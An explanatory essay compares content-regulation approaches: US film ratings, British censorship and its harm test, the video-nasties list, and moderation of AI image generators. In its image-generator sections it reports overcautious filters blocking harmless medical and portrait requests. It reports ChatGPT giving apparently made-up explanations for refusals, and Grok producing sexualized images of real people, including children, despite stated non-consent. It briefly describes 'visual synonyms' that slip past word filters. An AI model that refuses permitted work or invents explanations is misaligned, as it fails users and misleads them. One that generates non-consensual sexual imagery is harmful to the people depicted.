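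Deseret News (2025) reports that the board has between eight and thirteen raters, all parents who must have a child between 5 and 15 when they join. The association keeps most of their names secret so that producers and the public can't pressure them. A producer can ask for advice on a script, but the advice doesn't bind the board. Independent producers may reject a rating and release the film without one, but the association's members must accept a rating for every film they show in American cinemas.

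Under the American rating rules, a film's theme alone cannot earn it a rating stricter than PG-13, and only the way the film depicts that theme can take it to R. This provision would have settled Preminger's argument with Breen. The Classification and Rating Administration's *Common Descriptor Elements*, a public guide to what each rating allows, puts innuendo, double entendre, flirting and kissing at PG. *The Moon Is Blue* would probably be rated PG today, and parents would judge its attitude to chastity for themselves.

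### Counting one word

Most of the rating rules use loose terms such as "brief" nudity or "persistent" violence. The rule on the "harsher sexually-derived words", which in practice means mainly "fuck" and its variants, involves counting. It works in three steps:

1. If a film uses one of these words once, as an expletive, it must initially get at least a PG-13. An example would be a man who shouts the word after hitting his thumb with a hammer.
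2. If the film uses such an expletive more than once, it must get an R. It must also get an R for a single use in a sexual context, so the man cannot use the word even once to say what he did last night.
3. The raters can still give the film a PG-13 if two-thirds of them vote to do so in a special vote. They must believe that most American parents would find PG-13 appropriate, either because of the context or manner in which the film uses the words or because the words are inconspicuous.

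This wording comes from the July 2020 version of the rules. The association's public guide, released in November 2025, is consistent with it, allowing a PG-13 film one use of the word and, "although not the norm, possibly one or two more". The guide states that it does not replace the rules for filmmakers.

The first two steps are a rule list, with the advantages Kaplow expects of one. A screenwriter can count the uses before casting begins, and two raters will nearly always get the same total. The third step is an outcome judgment, but it applies only after the count has led to an R, and the rules specify who makes it, by what majority and on what grounds. The 1939 profanity clause listed the contexts in which a film could use "damn", such as literary quotation, whereas the rating rule doesn't try to predict which contexts will justify an exception.

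The higher majority may matter less than it seems. If nine raters watch a film, five can decide an ordinary rating by simple majority, and six can make the exception. The special vote probably works mainly by making the raters discuss whether the case is exceptional. The exception only allows a more lenient rating, but raters don't need a special vote to be stricter because the first step only sets a minimum.

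Exceptions of this kind can produce uneven results. In *The King's Speech* (2010), a therapist encourages George VI to swear because it helps with his stammer, and the film got an R. The distributor muted some of the words in a second version to get a PG-13. Five years earlier, an appeals board had given a PG-13 to *Gunner Palace*, a documentary about American soldiers in Iraq that contains the word about forty times. Both decisions are defensible, since the soldiers were real and parents might want teenagers to hear how they talked. But a producer who had read the rule could not have predicted either decision with much confidence.

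Counting expletives is also a crude way to measure what upsets parents. Under the guide, a PG-13 film may contain racial, ethnic and homophobic slurs, though an accumulation of them "may elevate to an R", depending on context. So two cheerful expletives earn an R unless the raters intervene, while repeated slurs earn one only if the raters decide they should. Many parents would surely find the slurs more upsetting. A fixed limit on slurs would not obviously be better, though, because it would treat a film about segregation like one that uses slurs for laughs.

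Meta had described its Instagram accounts for teenagers in terms of the PG-13 rating, and in March 2026 the Classification and Rating Administration announced that Meta had agreed to limit such references. A company can easily copy the published criteria, but much of what PG-13 means comes from a panel of parents who watch each film and vote.

### Have the ratings drifted?

A standard tied to what parents currently think can change without anybody rewriting it. Critics call the result "ratings creep", meaning that films with a given rating contain more violence, sex or swearing than they used to. Thompson and Yokota (2004), in *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films*, looked for it in 1,906 films released between 1992 and 2003. Using content scores from independent review services for parents, they found increases in all three within rating categories.

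The best-known figures, on gun violence, come from *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (Bushman and colleagues, 2013), which sampled half of the thirty top-selling films for each year from 1950 to 2012, 945 in all. Coders divided each film into five-minute segments and recorded which ones contained violence. Starting with films from 1985, the first full year of the PG-13 rating, they also recorded which violent segments involved guns. Gun violence in PG-13 films more than tripled after 1985. At the start of that period, PG-13 films contained about as much gun violence as G and PG films. From 2009, they contained as much violence as R-rated films, or more. *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson, 2017) extended the series to 2015 and found that the increase had continued.

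These figures show that PG-13 films changed, but not that the raters became more lenient. Studios now make many of their biggest action films for a PG-13 audience, so the category might contain more shooting even if the raters applied the same standard throughout. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need raters from different decades to judge the same films.

The coders and the raters also apply different criteria. A coder counts a segment if someone fires a gun at another person. Under the raters' current guide, PG-13 violence may be frequent or have some realism but generally can't be both realistic and pervasive, and the film may show some blood but should not linger on it. A film in which the hero shoots sixty guards without visible bloodshed can meet those limits more easily than one in which a single man bleeds to death. Studios therefore have a reason to keep the violence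 but remove its consequences. It isn't obvious that a bloodless shooting is better for a thirteen-year-old to watch than a bloody one.

The Classification and Rating Administration replies that the ratings are supposed to change. It says that as "American parents' sensitivities change, so too does the rating system", and it surveys parents regularly to keep up. In a 2022 survey of 1,500 parents, 91 percent found the ratings helpful and 84 percent found them accurate. The Motion Picture Association's *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026) again reports that 91 percent of parents say the ratings help them choose films.

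This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that the standards of 1985 were correct. But parents can find a rating useful without agreeing with where the raters draw each line. In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, Romer and colleagues (2018) tested one of those lines by showing 610 parents short scenes of gun violence without the blood and suffering. Parents typically thought the scenes suitable from age 15 if the shooting seemed justified and from 16 if it did not. This is evidence against the claim that PG-13 matches what parents think about gun violence, but it does not prove that the raters are wrong, because the scenes may look worse out of context.

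Parents' opinions may also depend on what they have just been watching. In an earlier experiment, *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies* (2014), Romer and colleagues showed 1,000 parents six violent or sexual clips in a row and asked the youngest age at which a child should see each film. For violence, the average answer fell from 16.9 years at the first clip to 13.9 at the last, and for sex it fell from 17.2 to 14.0. The effect may not last beyond one sitting, but raters watch films for years and could become desensitized too. Under the association's rules, when a producer submits several cuts of the same film, the head of the rating office may space out the screenings so that the raters don't become less sensitive to it.

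## Britain: from 43 grounds for refusal to a test of harm

The British Board of Film Censors started work in January 1913 with two firm rules, which banned showing nudity and the living figure of Christ. For everything else, its examiners judged for themselves what would offend against morals or upset an audience, according to The Bioscope's *What the censor saw* (2012). By 1916 their decisions had produced a list of 43 grounds for cutting or refusing a film.

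T. P. O'Connor, a journalist and MP who had just become the Board's president, presented the list to the National Council of Public Morals' inquiry into cinema-going. The BBFC says the list came from the Board's annual reports for 1913 to 1915, so it recorded cuts that examiners had already made. Thalberg's committee compiled the American list in much the same way eleven years later.

Some of the grounds name elements that an examiner can look for, such as nude figures, executions, confinements (childbirth), and men and women in bed together. Others require the examiner's judgment. A love scene could be passionate but not "excessively" so, bathers had to stay within "the limits of propriety", and actors could show their underclothing only when necessary. "Scenes suggestive of immorality" would have covered most of what Sturges wrote. The first ground on the list is "ambiguous" titles. Titles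 carried the dialogue in silent films, so the Board was objecting to the kind of deniable hint that Joy and Breen later encouraged.

Several grounds banned whole subjects, regardless of how a film treated them. One was "relations of capital and labour". Another barred stories that showed British officers in India "in an odious light". The purpose of these grounds was to protect powerful people from criticism, so clearer wording would not have improved them.

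Accounts differ on how binding the list was. Learning on Screen calls the 43 items examples of past cuts, while the University of Westminster (2012) describes them as grounds "laid down for the guidance of examiners". Julian Petley, who studies British censorship, writes in *Don't Mention the War* that the Board worked with numerous rules, or "exceptions", until 1932. Wartime bombing destroyed most of the early files, so nobody can check which account is right.

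The Board's decisions suggest that it set the list aside when it wanted to. "The drug habit" was one of the 43 grounds, and in 1923 the Board rejected *Human Wreckage*, an earnest film against addiction. But the year before, it had passed the British film *Cocaine* after the title was changed to *While London Sleeps* and the producer defied the Board by getting the film shown in Manchester. The Board refused a certificate to *Dawn* (1928), about the execution of the nurse Edith Cavell, but many local councils let cinemas show it anyway.

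Examiners could also refuse a film without identifying anything wrong with it. They wrote that the French experimental film *The Seashell and the Clergyman* (1928) was almost meaningless and added, "If there is a meaning, it is doubtless objectionable."

### Deciding without a code

The Board had a general principle as well as its list. In its report for 1919, summarized in the Church Times' *Censors of the cinema* (1920), it said it would pass nothing "calculated to demoralize an audience". An examiner could use that principle against a film that contained nothing on the list.

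This gave the examiners considerable power in the 1930s, when British producers had to submit scripts and plans as well as finished films. In 1933 the studio Gaumont-British proposed *A German Tragedy*, about a Jewish doctor who loses his job and family because of antisemitism. Colonel Hanna, the senior script examiner, thought the story itself would probably be "quite free from any objectionable feature", but he turned it down because feeling ran high in London and the film might provoke a disturbance. Petley lists anti-Nazi films and projects that the Board blocked before the war, while the government was trying to stay on good terms with Germany. In December 1938 the MP Geoffrey Mander told the House of Commons that "nothing anti-Fascist" could get through.

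Hanna's prediction may have been right, since even an unobjectionable film can cause a disturbance. But banning whatever might cause trouble lets the people most likely to make trouble decide what everyone else can see. The examiners and presidents were also likely to share the government's view of what counted as trouble, since four of the five examiners had military backgrounds and the presidents were former senior politicians or officials.

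In 1948 a new secretary, Arthur Watkins, and a new president, Sidney Harris, reduced the Board's policy to three questions:

1. Was the story, an incident or the dialogue likely to impair the public's moral standards by making excuses for vice or crime?
2. Was it likely to offend "reasonably minded" cinema audiences?
3. What effect would it have on children?

All three questions call for outcome judgments, and the first is close to the opening principle of the Production Code. The Board did not add a list like the Code's Particular Applications, and apparently valued being able to change its mind. Watkins, in a parody of Kipling's "If—", advised the would-be censor to "rule, and not make rules your master". A written code would also have had less force in Britain than in Hollywood, because local councils could overrule the Board.

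*The Man with the Golden Arm* illustrates the advantage. The American association had to rewrite its Code before it could accept films about addiction. In Britain, Evans explains in *The BBFC files*, the Home Office told the Board that it did not mind the subject if a film did not make drug-taking attractive or stress the profits of dealing. The Board gave Preminger's film an X certificate in 1956, after cuts to the details of preparing the drug. The X, which the Board had introduced in 1951, let examiners approve a film for adults only.

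The examiners' reports on *Look Back in Anger* show how they reached such decisions. *From the 'Angry' Fifties to the 'Swinging' Sixties* (Aldgate and Robertson, 2005) quotes two readers' 1958 comments on the film script. Audrey Field thought the story suited an A certificate, which admitted children with an adult, but that the "gross and violent language" made it sound like an X. The company could tone down the dialogue, or the Board could either abandon its standards and give the film an A anyway or pass it uncut as an X. She wrote that passing it as an X might be "politic" because many people "who ought to know" considered the playwright, John Osborne, beyond criticism.

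Field was weighing the words, the likely audience and the Board's reputation together. She also found the script dull and thought hard manual labour might cure its angry hero. Her colleague Frank Crofts called the hero a "seedy little twerp". These opinions have little to do with whether the film would harm anyone, but an examiner who dislikes a film this much may well find it easier to believe that it would.

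Examiners without a code could still be strict about particular words. The BBFC's *The 1950s* records that the Board made the producers of *Room at the Top* (1958) remove "lust" and "bitch". The Board also had unpublished policies on some subjects. The BBFC's *Shock Corridor* describes an "unwritten policy" that a film could treat mental illness seriously but not sensationally. The Board rejected *Behind Locked Doors* under this policy in 1948. An unwritten rule can be as strict as a written one, but the distributor learns of it only after buying the film.

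Some people outside the Board wanted firmer rules. In April 1972, the MP Michael McNair-Wilson told the Home Secretary that local authorities were losing confidence in the Board's judgment and asked whether the Board needed a statutory code (Hansard, 1972).

### "Deprave and corrupt"

The criminal law had meanwhile adopted an outcome judgment of its own. The first section of the Obscene Publications Act 1959, headed *Test of obscenity*, makes a work obscene if its effect, "taken as a whole", is to "tend to deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read, see or hear it. A jury therefore has to decide several things:

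- **The audience.** Jurors consider who is likely to encounter the work in the actual circumstances. A film of a surgical operation might have one audience in a medical school and a very different one if a trader sold it outside a primary school.
- **The whole work.** One shocking page does not make a novel obscene. If an article consists of separate items, as a magazine does, one obscene item is enough.
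- **The effect.** The work must tend to make those people morally worse. The prosecution does not have to produce somebody whom it has corrupted.

The phrase "deprave and corrupt" was in use by 1868, when Lord Chief Justice Cockburn asked whether a work would have that effect on "those whose minds are open to such immoral influences", according to EBSCO's history of obscenity law. His wording invited courts to imagine the most impressionable reader, whereas the 1959 Act directed them to consider the likely one.

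The test also differs from the everyday meaning of "obscene", which *Obscene communication and publication*, a law textbook chapter, gives as filthy, lewd or disgusting. The chapter says the legal meaning is narrower in some ways and possibly wider in others. The wording of the Act would not cover a film so disgusting that it put viewers off violence, but it might cover a charming film that made cruelty look fun.

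In November 1960 a jury acquitted Penguin Books of obscenity for publishing *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a year after the US Supreme Court had overturned a ban on the French film of the novel. Sir Norman Gwatkin, who worked in the office that censored British plays, said that since hearing the evidence at the trial he had begun "to wonder who one is trying to protect". The Obscene Publications Act, under which Penguin was tried, did not cover films shown in cinemas until 1977, so it became important to the film trade only shortly before video recorders arrived.

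### The video nasties

In the early 1980s no law required anybody to classify videos, so shops could rent out horror films that the Board had cut, rejected or never seen. Newspapers campaigned against "video nasties", a term nobody defined clearly. The Board started a voluntary rating scheme, but many small distributors ignored it. Police began seizing tapes under the 1959 Act.

A shopkeeper with several hundred titles could not easily tell which ones a jury would think likely to deprave and corrupt customers. A certificate from the Board did not settle the question. Kermode notes in *In the realm of Censor* that the police could confiscate tapes of *The Evil Dead* and *The House by the Cemetery* in the same versions the Board had approved for cinemas. One court's verdict did not decide the next case, so one dealer might be convicted over a tape and another acquitted over the same tape in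 a different town. Retailers asked the authorities which titles to avoid.

The Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP) responded with a list of video cassettes. According to the list's own description, quoted in the BFI's *Vile VHS*, these had been "successfully proceeded against" under the Act or were the subject of pending proceedings. The list therefore included expected convictions as well as past ones.

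*The DPP List of 'Video Nasties'* (Petley, 2013) describes a series of lists whose contents changed, although people often speak of a single list. The BFI's *Where to begin with video nasties* counts 72 titles that appeared at some point. Prosecutors succeeded against 39 of them but never against the other 33, so being listed did not prove that a film was obscene. The BBFC counts 70 titles that the DPP had prosecuted or was waiting to prosecute. The two totals probably differ because titles were added and removed.

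The list did not stop doubtful seizures either. Hysteria Lives, a fan site about horror films, reports that police took copies of *City of the Living Dead*, although the tape was essentially the version shown in cinemas with an X certificate. The film was never on the DPP's list, but some trade magazines included it in their own lists of banned titles. A fan site is not ideal evidence for a police seizure, but if it is right about the magazines, the trade wanted guidance badly enough to write longer lists than the official one.

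Unlike O'Connor's grounds and the Production Code, the DPP's list named finished films instead of things that films might contain. A shopkeeper could check a box against it in seconds, but a director could not learn from it which scene had got a film listed, and a distributor could not use it to assess a new film. Petley argued in 1984 that the selection was essentially arbitrary, while Martin Barker, another early scholar of the subject, thought the nasties had enough in common to form a loose genre, like film noir. Petley's view fits how the list grew, since a film's chances of being listed must have depended partly on which tapes the police happened to pick up.

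Prosecution also came too late to prevent whatever harm the films did. The BBFC's *The Video Recordings Act* notes that the authorities could act only after release, when many copies were already in people's homes. Parliament responded with the Video Recordings Act 1984, which required most films on video to have a certificate before anyone could sell or rent them. The Board got the job of issuing the certificates and changed the last word of its name from Censors to Classification.

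The 1959 test is still in force, but Parliament has since added a more specific offence. In its guidance *Obscene Publications*, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to charge possession of extreme pornography under a later law that lists particular kinds of image, such as realistic pictures of acts that threaten a person's life. Prosecutors may still use the 1959 Act against people who distribute the material.

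### The harm test of 1994

In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered two-year-old James Bulger, and newspapers blamed violent videos, with little evidence. The following year Parliament told the Board what to consider when classifying a video. *Part VII Obscenity and Pornography and Videos* of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 requires the Board to have "special regard" to any harm that a work may cause to potential viewers or, "through their behaviour, to society". The harm must come from how the work deals with criminal behaviour, illegal drugs, violence, horrific behaviour or incidents, or human sexual activity.

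This combines a short list with an outcome judgment. Examiners check for five subjects, but none of them counts against a film in itself. A drama in which a teenager dies of an overdose and a comedy that explains how to cook the drug both deal with illegal drugs, so O'Connor's ground on "the drug habit" would have covered both. Under the test of harm, the examiner has to judge what each film might lead people to do.

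The harm test is broader than "deprave and corrupt" in one respect, because it includes harm to people who never watch the film. It also covers children who are likely to see a video if the Board gives it a certificate, which matters because a family may keep a tape labelled 18 at home. The Board does not have to find that anybody's morals will suffer, and harm is only one consideration "among the other relevant factors".

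A distributor who disagrees with the Board's decision can appeal to the Video Appeals Committee, which is independent of the Board. In one case, the Board refused to let licensed sex shops sell several explicit videos, partly because children might see them at home. The committee allowed the distributors' appeal because it considered the risk of harm to children insignificant on the evidence it had. The Board asked the High Court to overturn that decision and lost, according to the 2000 judgment published by the legal database BAILII. The British system thus gave distributors considerably more protection than Breen's office or the Dallas board had.

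### Published guidelines and public opinion

The guidelines that replaced the Board's unwritten policy set out what each age rating generally allows, but examiners must also consider the context of each work. A distributor can therefore make a fair guess at a film's rating before submitting it, although the guidelines do not guarantee a result. The Board revises them every four or five years after consulting the public.

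For the current version, which took effect in May 2024, the Board consulted 12,000 people, its largest sample so far. The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* describes an online survey, focus groups, screenings, and film parties at which teenagers watched with their friends. The researchers used 33 full-length films, 28 trailers and 151 clips. Showing people whole films was better than asking them about "violence" in general, because two people who say they dislike violence may have different scenes in mind.

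Respondents worried most about sexual violence, as in 2019, but suicide and self-harm had risen to second place. They were also more concerned about violence generally, so an especially intense scene may now lead to a higher rating. But they were slightly more relaxed about cannabis in films rated 12A, provided that a film did not glamorise it or show it often or in detail. They wanted less sexual detail at 12A but accepted stronger sexual jokes at 15. Parents disliked words such as "bitch". The Board cut that word from *Room at the Top* in 1958, but now considers a higher age rating for such language instead.

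According to the Board's own figures, 90 percent of parents trust its ratings all or most of the time, and 87 percent agree with them all or most of the time. These figures measure approval, so they cannot show whether a film rated 15 harms fourteen-year-olds.

### The evidence of harm

Critics have pressed this point hardest where the Board cuts or refuses films for adults. In 2012 the Board announced a stricter policy on sexual and sadistic violence. Melon Farmers (2012), a website that campaigns against censorship, complained that experts had found "little conclusive evidence" of harm, so the Board had asked "Tom, Dick, Harry and Sharon instead". The Board had commissioned research on both expert evidence and public opinion. The BBFC's *Research* page lists a review by the psychologist Guy Cumberbatch and a report on sexual and sadistic violence, both from 2012.

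The Board's reply rests partly on a broad definition of harm. In its guidelines, the BBFC (2009) said that adults should be free to choose what they watch unless it is illegal or potentially harmful. It counted both harm from viewers' behaviour and "moral harm", such as dulling a viewer's empathy. In 2012 the Board said that its new policy took account of "key areas of public concern". It need not wait for proof of harm, because the 1994 Act refers to harm that a work *may* cause.

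This is a reasonable answer for age ratings. If most parents think a scene is too much for a twelve-year-old, the Board has a good reason to rate the film 15 even if no experiment has shown an injury, and adults can still watch it. The answer is much weaker as a reason to stop adults from seeing a film. A survey can show that people believe a film is harmful, but they may believe this because it disgusts them, and the guidelines allow adults to watch disgusting things. Moral harm makes the problem worse because it is so hard to measure that a critic could hardly ever disprove a claim of it.

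Petley (2009), in *Setting the censorship standard*, prefers the approach of a Home Office committee led by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In 1979 it recommended dropping the phrase "deprave and corrupt" and banning material only where there was good reason to think it caused harm. This would have given adults more protection from bans based on other people's disgust, but officials would still have had to decide how much evidence of harm was enough.

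### Software that finds the elements

The Board now uses AI for part of this work. According to the BBFC (2026), it built a tool to help classify the whole catalogue of the streaming service HBO Max before its British launch in March 2026. The tool marks passages that contain violence, nudity or bad language, and the Board's compliance officers review them and decide the age rating. They finished the job in six months, and without the tool it would have taken about 1,570 working days of officers' time.

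The tool marks elements, and the officers judge what they mean in context. The tool saves the most time on material that is easy to recognize, such as a naked body or a swear word. It may help less with a politely worded threat, or with a scene like Mrs. Danvers handling Rebecca's nightgown, because an officer who relies on it to find difficult passages could miss one that contains nothing for it to mark.

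## Image generators: banned words, look-alike content and pictures of real people

The BBFC's software looks for nudity and swearing in finished films. Early image generators relied on a cruder check, which looked for forbidden words in the user's request before any picture was made. OpenAI began testing one of these generators, DALL·E 2, in April 2022. It turned a short written description, called a prompt, into a picture. According to OpenAI's web page *DALL·E 2*, the company would not generate an image if its filters found that a prompt or an uploaded picture might break its policy, which barred "violent, adult, or political content, among other categories".

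### Banned words and visual synonyms

Checking a prompt for listed words is quick and takes little computing power, but many of the words have innocent uses. In February 2023 MIT Technology Review reported that another generator, Midjourney, was blocking "placenta", "fallopian tubes" and other terms for the reproductive system. A midwife who wanted a diagram for an antenatal class could not request one using the ordinary terms. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told the magazine that the ban was a stopgap to prevent shocking or gory pictures while the company improved the AI.

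Word filters also missed pictures that developers wanted to block, as OpenAI acknowledged in a risk document published with DALL·E 2. Year 2049's *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter article summarizing the document, gives the example of a man with a stained shirt. The filter blocked the request if the stain was described as blood but allowed it if the word was ketchup, although the two pictures could look much the same. OpenAI called such substitutes "visual synonyms". Its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, a 2023 safety report on the next version, defines them as "benign words" that can produce content the company wants to moderate.

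In *Psycho*, Hitchcock used chocolate syrup as a visual synonym for blood, and nobody reading a list of props would have objected to it. Banning more words doesn't solve the problem, because adding "ketchup" to the list would block pictures of hamburgers and still leave plenty of other red liquids. The filter checks words to enforce a policy about pictures. OpenAI concluded in 2022 that a better filter would have to consider the pictures a prompt tends to produce as well as its words.

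Developers kept improving the filters and added other checks. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported that the company had improved its text filters after users had made more than three million images. When people asked for DALL·E 3 pictures through ChatGPT, it sometimes refused to write the prompt for the image generator. OpenAI also used classifiers to check prompts. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists current safeguards for every stage at which a developer can intervene, from cleaning the training data to acting on complaints.

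A classifier that checks the finished image can detect a stain that looks like blood, whatever the user called it in the prompt. It may also block a picture of spilled ketchup, because it can assess only how the stain looks.

### Banned names at Adobe Stock

Adobe Stock, a marketplace where photographers and illustrators sell pictures, still uses a list. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, updated in June 2026, bar sellers from putting the names of artists, real people or fictional characters in the prompts, titles or keywords of AI-generated pictures. The list also covers government agencies, works still in copyright, and descriptions that imply a picture shows a real news event. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* adds phrases such as "in the style of" and "inspired by", and its examples of forbidden names include Banksy, Pikachu and Gandalf.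 Adobe accepts some photographs and illustrations that refer to real people for editorial use, but not AI-generated ones.

Read literally, the list stops a seller from asking for a still life "in the tradition of" seventeenth-century Dutch painting, although nobody owns that tradition. It also doesn't cover a prompt that describes a famous singer's face, hair and costume without naming the singer. Adobe handles that case with a separate rule, which requires a model release (the person's signed permission) for any AI-generated picture that depicts an identifiable person, is based on one or is intended to portray one. If the person is invented, the seller ticks a box to certify this.

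The list of names suits a marketplace better than a general image generator. Sellers can read it before they start work, and one who loses a keyword can usually choose another. Adobe can check titles and keywords itself, but it often has to trust sellers about the prompts they typed into another company's generator. The model release matters more than the list, because it depends on whether the person depicted agreed rather than on which words the seller used.

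### Blocked requests and missing appeals

Most people who use a generator have no list to read. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago studied what companies tell users about moderation and what users say happens to them. Between September and December 2024, they first collected the policies of 14 online tools that produce text, pictures or both, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney and xAI's Grok. The policies were spread across 44 web pages.

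The policies prohibited many kinds of content but gave few details about enforcement. Seven of the 14 tools disclosed using automated detectors or filters, and five mentioned human reviewers. Twelve made users responsible for both their prompts and the tool's output, even though users can't fully control the output. Only five clearly explained how to appeal without taking legal action, and most of these appeals were for restricted accounts rather than blocked images. DreamStudio, which blurred images that might be offensive, told unhappy users that they could "always try again with a different prompt".

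For the second half of the study, the researchers searched Reddit discussions of six of the tools. They kept 1,123 relevant posts and analyzed a random sample of 130, along with their 3,839 comments. Users of all six tools gave examples of the systems blocking pornography, scams or hate speech, and some were grateful for it. But users of five tools also complained that the systems had blocked harmless requests. One person wanted a portrait and believed that the filter had blocked "headshot" because of its violent meaning. Another could not get a picture of Batman marrying Catwoman, but could get one of Nightwing marrying Starfire, two other comic-book heroes.

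Users of all six tools said moderation ignored the purpose of creative work. They reported the tools treated horror and fantasy as violence, and romance and art as sexual content. Some had trouble with historical and educational material. One user got so many warnings "for nothing" that they stopped using the tool.

None of the image services that blocked particular words published a list of them. A secret list doesn't give users the advance notice that Kaplow values in rules, but it blocks the same innocent requests as a published one. Companies have a reason to keep the list secret, since evaders could use a published list to see which words to avoid. But determined evaders can find the blocked words by trial and error, while ordinary users give up sooner.

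Asking the chatbot for an explanation did not help much. When one of a user's four pencil sketches of foxes was censored, ChatGPT replied that it didn't know why. Other users received explanations that the chatbot had apparently made up. Breen, by contrast, told Sturges that the cigarette was the problem. Appeals could also be very slow, and one user reported waiting five months to recover an account.

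We can't use the Reddit half of the study to estimate how often moderation goes wrong, because people are more likely to post about a refusal than about a request that worked. The researchers also couldn't see the filters at work, so the person who blamed "headshot" may have been wrong about the cause, as people were probably wrong about Hollywood's three-second limit on kisses. The evidence for the missing appeals is stronger, because the researchers found that gap in the companies' own policies.

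### What happened with Grok

Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into Elon Musk's social network X, failed in the opposite direction. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give it a photograph of a real person and tell it in a few words how to alter the picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes altered pictures that showed children undressed, in sexualized positions and sometimes being physically hurt. Adults were targets too. Vergnolle cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's output.

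X first responded publicly by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as somebody who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Like Britain's prosecutions of video dealers, such a penalty comes too late to prevent the harm. Later in January, X limited the Grok account's image editing to paying subscribers, then announced that it had stopped the account from putting real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. According to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), Politico found that these changes did not apply to people who used Grok's built-in assistant.

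Reuters then tested Grok with prompts stating that the person in the photograph had not consented, and it still generated sexualized pictures, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports. No filter can reliably tell from a photograph whether someone consented, but in these tests the user had told Grok that the person had not.

Vergnolle blames the company's priorities and argues that it removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess. Some of the evidence comes from claims in lawsuits that no court has yet decided. But Vergnolle also cites internal documents, reported in the press, that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

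The European Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened investigations into X in January 2026. Ofcom can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies generally that they had only weeks left to put in measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In October it began deciding whether X had met its legal duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content. It had also found that some users who had not verified their age could reach pornography on X, and X changed its systems to block this.

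The Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok. In one of them, X described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026, nearly a year after the investigation began.

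Vergnolle therefore asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has. The question is fair for Grok, since existing law already applied to X. But most of the smaller apps that undress people in photographs are not part of a large platform. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* notes that the Digital Services Act may not cover them, so a separate ban had a purpose.

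### Why nudity is the wrong test

Suppose a man uses an image generator to turn a colleague's staff photo into a picture of her kneeling in a dog collar, fully clothed. A rule against nudity allows the picture, but if he sends it to everyone they work with, she may be as humiliated as she would be by a fake nude. The same rule blocks an adult model who wants a nude picture of herself for her portfolio. If the rule's purpose is to protect the people in the pictures, it is both under-inclusive and over-inclusive in the way Schauer describes.

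X's announcement about bikinis extended the rule from naked bodies to revealing clothes. This would stop many more of the abusive pictures, but it still wouldn't cover the picture of the woman in the dog collar. If a list also banned collars, leads and kneeling, it would block pictures of dog trainers and gardeners.

The colleague's main complaint is that somebody sexualized her without asking. The model agreed to her picture, so she has no complaint, although it is far more explicit. Consent therefore separates the two cases better than any description of what the pictures contain, but it is harder to check. An examiner can study a picture's elements, meaning and probable effects and still not know whether the person agreed to it. Breen seldom faced this problem because the actors in the films he reviewed had signed contracts.

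Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, reached a similar view in July 2024 when it ruled on two AI-generated nudes that resembled female public figures, one Indian and one American. Meta had removed the American picture but left the Indian one on Instagram, although a user had reported it, until the Board took up the case.

Meta's rule banned "derogatory sexualized photoshop". The Board advised the company to replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual", and "photoshop" with a broader term for manipulated media. "Photoshop" refers to one way of making a picture, so users might not realize that the rule also covered images AI had generated from scratch. "Derogatory" made the rule depend on whether a picture was insulting, and a flattering fake nude arguably isn't, even though the woman in it didn't consent.

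The Board also had to consider how Meta could find out who had consented. Meta had relied on press coverage to identify the American picture as a violation, and there had been none of the Indian one. A private person would be even less likely to make the news. The Board advised Meta to treat signs that AI had made or altered a sexual picture as evidence that consent was missing. This rule of thumb will sometimes be wrong about people who make such pictures of themselves, but it doesn't require the victim to be famous.

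### Three legal definitions

The European Union, Britain and the United States all now have laws that refer to consent, but they combine it with different descriptions of the picture. The European ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. In England and Wales the relevant offenses are in the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which Parliament has amended to cover fakes. The American law is the Take It Down Act of 2025. For pictures of adults, they compare as follows:

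| | European Union | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conduct** | Supplying or using an AI system that makes the material | Creating, requesting or sharing the picture | Publishing the picture or threatening to |
| **Content** | A person's "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities" | A person in an "intimate state", including body parts "covered only with underwear" | Uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, or sexually explicit conduct |
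| **Realism** | "Realistic" material | Must appear to be a photograph or film | "Indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" |
| **Consent** | "Freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" | The person does not consent, and the maker does not reasonably believe that they do | The person did not consent to publication |

All three definitions cover a convincing fake nude, though the American offense requires somebody to publish it or threaten to. The prosecution must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. Only the British definition clearly covers a convincing fake of a woman in underwear. The European Union expressly excludes "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed". A fake of her in a bikini is also outside the European and American definitions, and a British court might have to decide whether a bikini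 counts as underwear. X's own restriction on bikinis was therefore stricter, on paper, than the law Europe passed after the scandal.

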